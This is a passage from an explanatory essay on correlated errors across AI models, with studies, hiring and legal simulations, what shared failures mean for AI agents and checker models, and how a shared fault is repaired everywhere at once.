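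In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if errors were independent. In the example, the ratio is 100. Across three datasets, they found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

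Human recruiters share prejudices too, but to different degrees. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly had a better chance elsewhere. They also report that more than 700 companies used the same hiring software vendor, HireVue, in 2021, although a vendor may adapt its product for each client.

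### How often language models make the same mistake

Organisations might avoid these problems by choosing different models, if the models erred differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so choosing different models may offer less protection as models improve.

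In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job rather than rejected because of a shared error.

Other results from the same simulations favour shared models. Firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similarity. As the researchers Peng and Garg had predicted, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when every firm used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from. Monoculture concentrates rejections on fewer people, but it doesn't make everyone worse off.

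*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, although its questions are too different for a direct comparison. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain part of that gap. But if their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

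### What this means for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks themselves, such as making payments or changing records. If 10,000 companies each let an agent make 100 important decisions a day, the agents will make 100 million decisions in 100 days. If none of those decisions causes a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one disaster every 33 days.

That limit assumes that errors are independent. If all the agents run on the same model, an unfamiliar type of invoice or a malicious message could mislead thousands of them on the same day. The record contains only 100 trials for such a shared cause, one for each day. The limit is then 3% of days, or about 11 days a year, and thousands of companies could have losses on each of those days.

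Using a second model to check an agent's decisions may help less than it appears to. Suppose both are wrong on 2% of cases, and each case has three possible wrong answers. If their errors were independent, the checker would repeat about 0.7% of the agent's mistakes. Now suppose the checker is wrong on half of the cases the agent gets wrong (an invented figure), and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data. The checker would then miss 30% of the agent's mistakes, about 45 times as many. A check that uses different information, such as a limit on payments or a call to the supplier, is less likely to share the agent's error.

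The language model studies used exam questions and ratings of CVs, so they show that models share errors but not how often agents cause large losses. Driverless cars, which also act without waiting for human approval, indicate how much experience such an estimate needs. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Even with no deaths, that would be just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires to show a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers. The comparison would also have to treat every version of the software as the same driver.

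### Fixing a shared fault everywhere at once

A single repair can remove a shared fault everywhere, as when YouTube deletes a bad reference file. This is a great advantage over scattered human errors, since no manager can correct a thousand clerks' separate misunderstandings with one fix.

Suppose an office makes ten harmful errors a day, and a cause produces 50 errors on average before somebody identifies it. If one software fault causes all the errors, the office finds it after five days and 50 errors. If the errors come from 1,000 clerks who have each misunderstood a different rule, each clerk makes one error every 100 days. Finding a typical clerk's misunderstanding then takes almost 14 years, and the office makes about 50,000 errors before it has corrected everyone.

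Large deployments also reveal rare faults sooner. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error once in about 5,000 years of running. With 5,000 copies in use, such a fault would cause an error about once a year, and one repair would then protect every copy.

This argument is strong where errors are frequent, visible and easy to reverse. It is much weaker for the $1 billion payment error, because the first occurrence does the damage. Someone must also be willing to fix the error. Robodebt, for example, kept using income averaging for years after lawyers and staff had raised concerns about it.

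A repair can introduce a new fault, and central control then spreads that fault as quickly as it would spread a working repair. When Knight tried to repair a fault on one server, it spread the fault to all eight. Littlewood and Strigini describe evidence that in some large systems, a further fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

A company can limit this risk by installing a repair on a few systems first and extending it to others as clean results accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this approach for driverless cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the risk. Repairing systems in stages takes longer, and the old fault keeps causing errors in every system still waiting for the repair. If the fault is doing serious damage,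 it may be safer to switch the affected function off everywhere while the company tests the repair.
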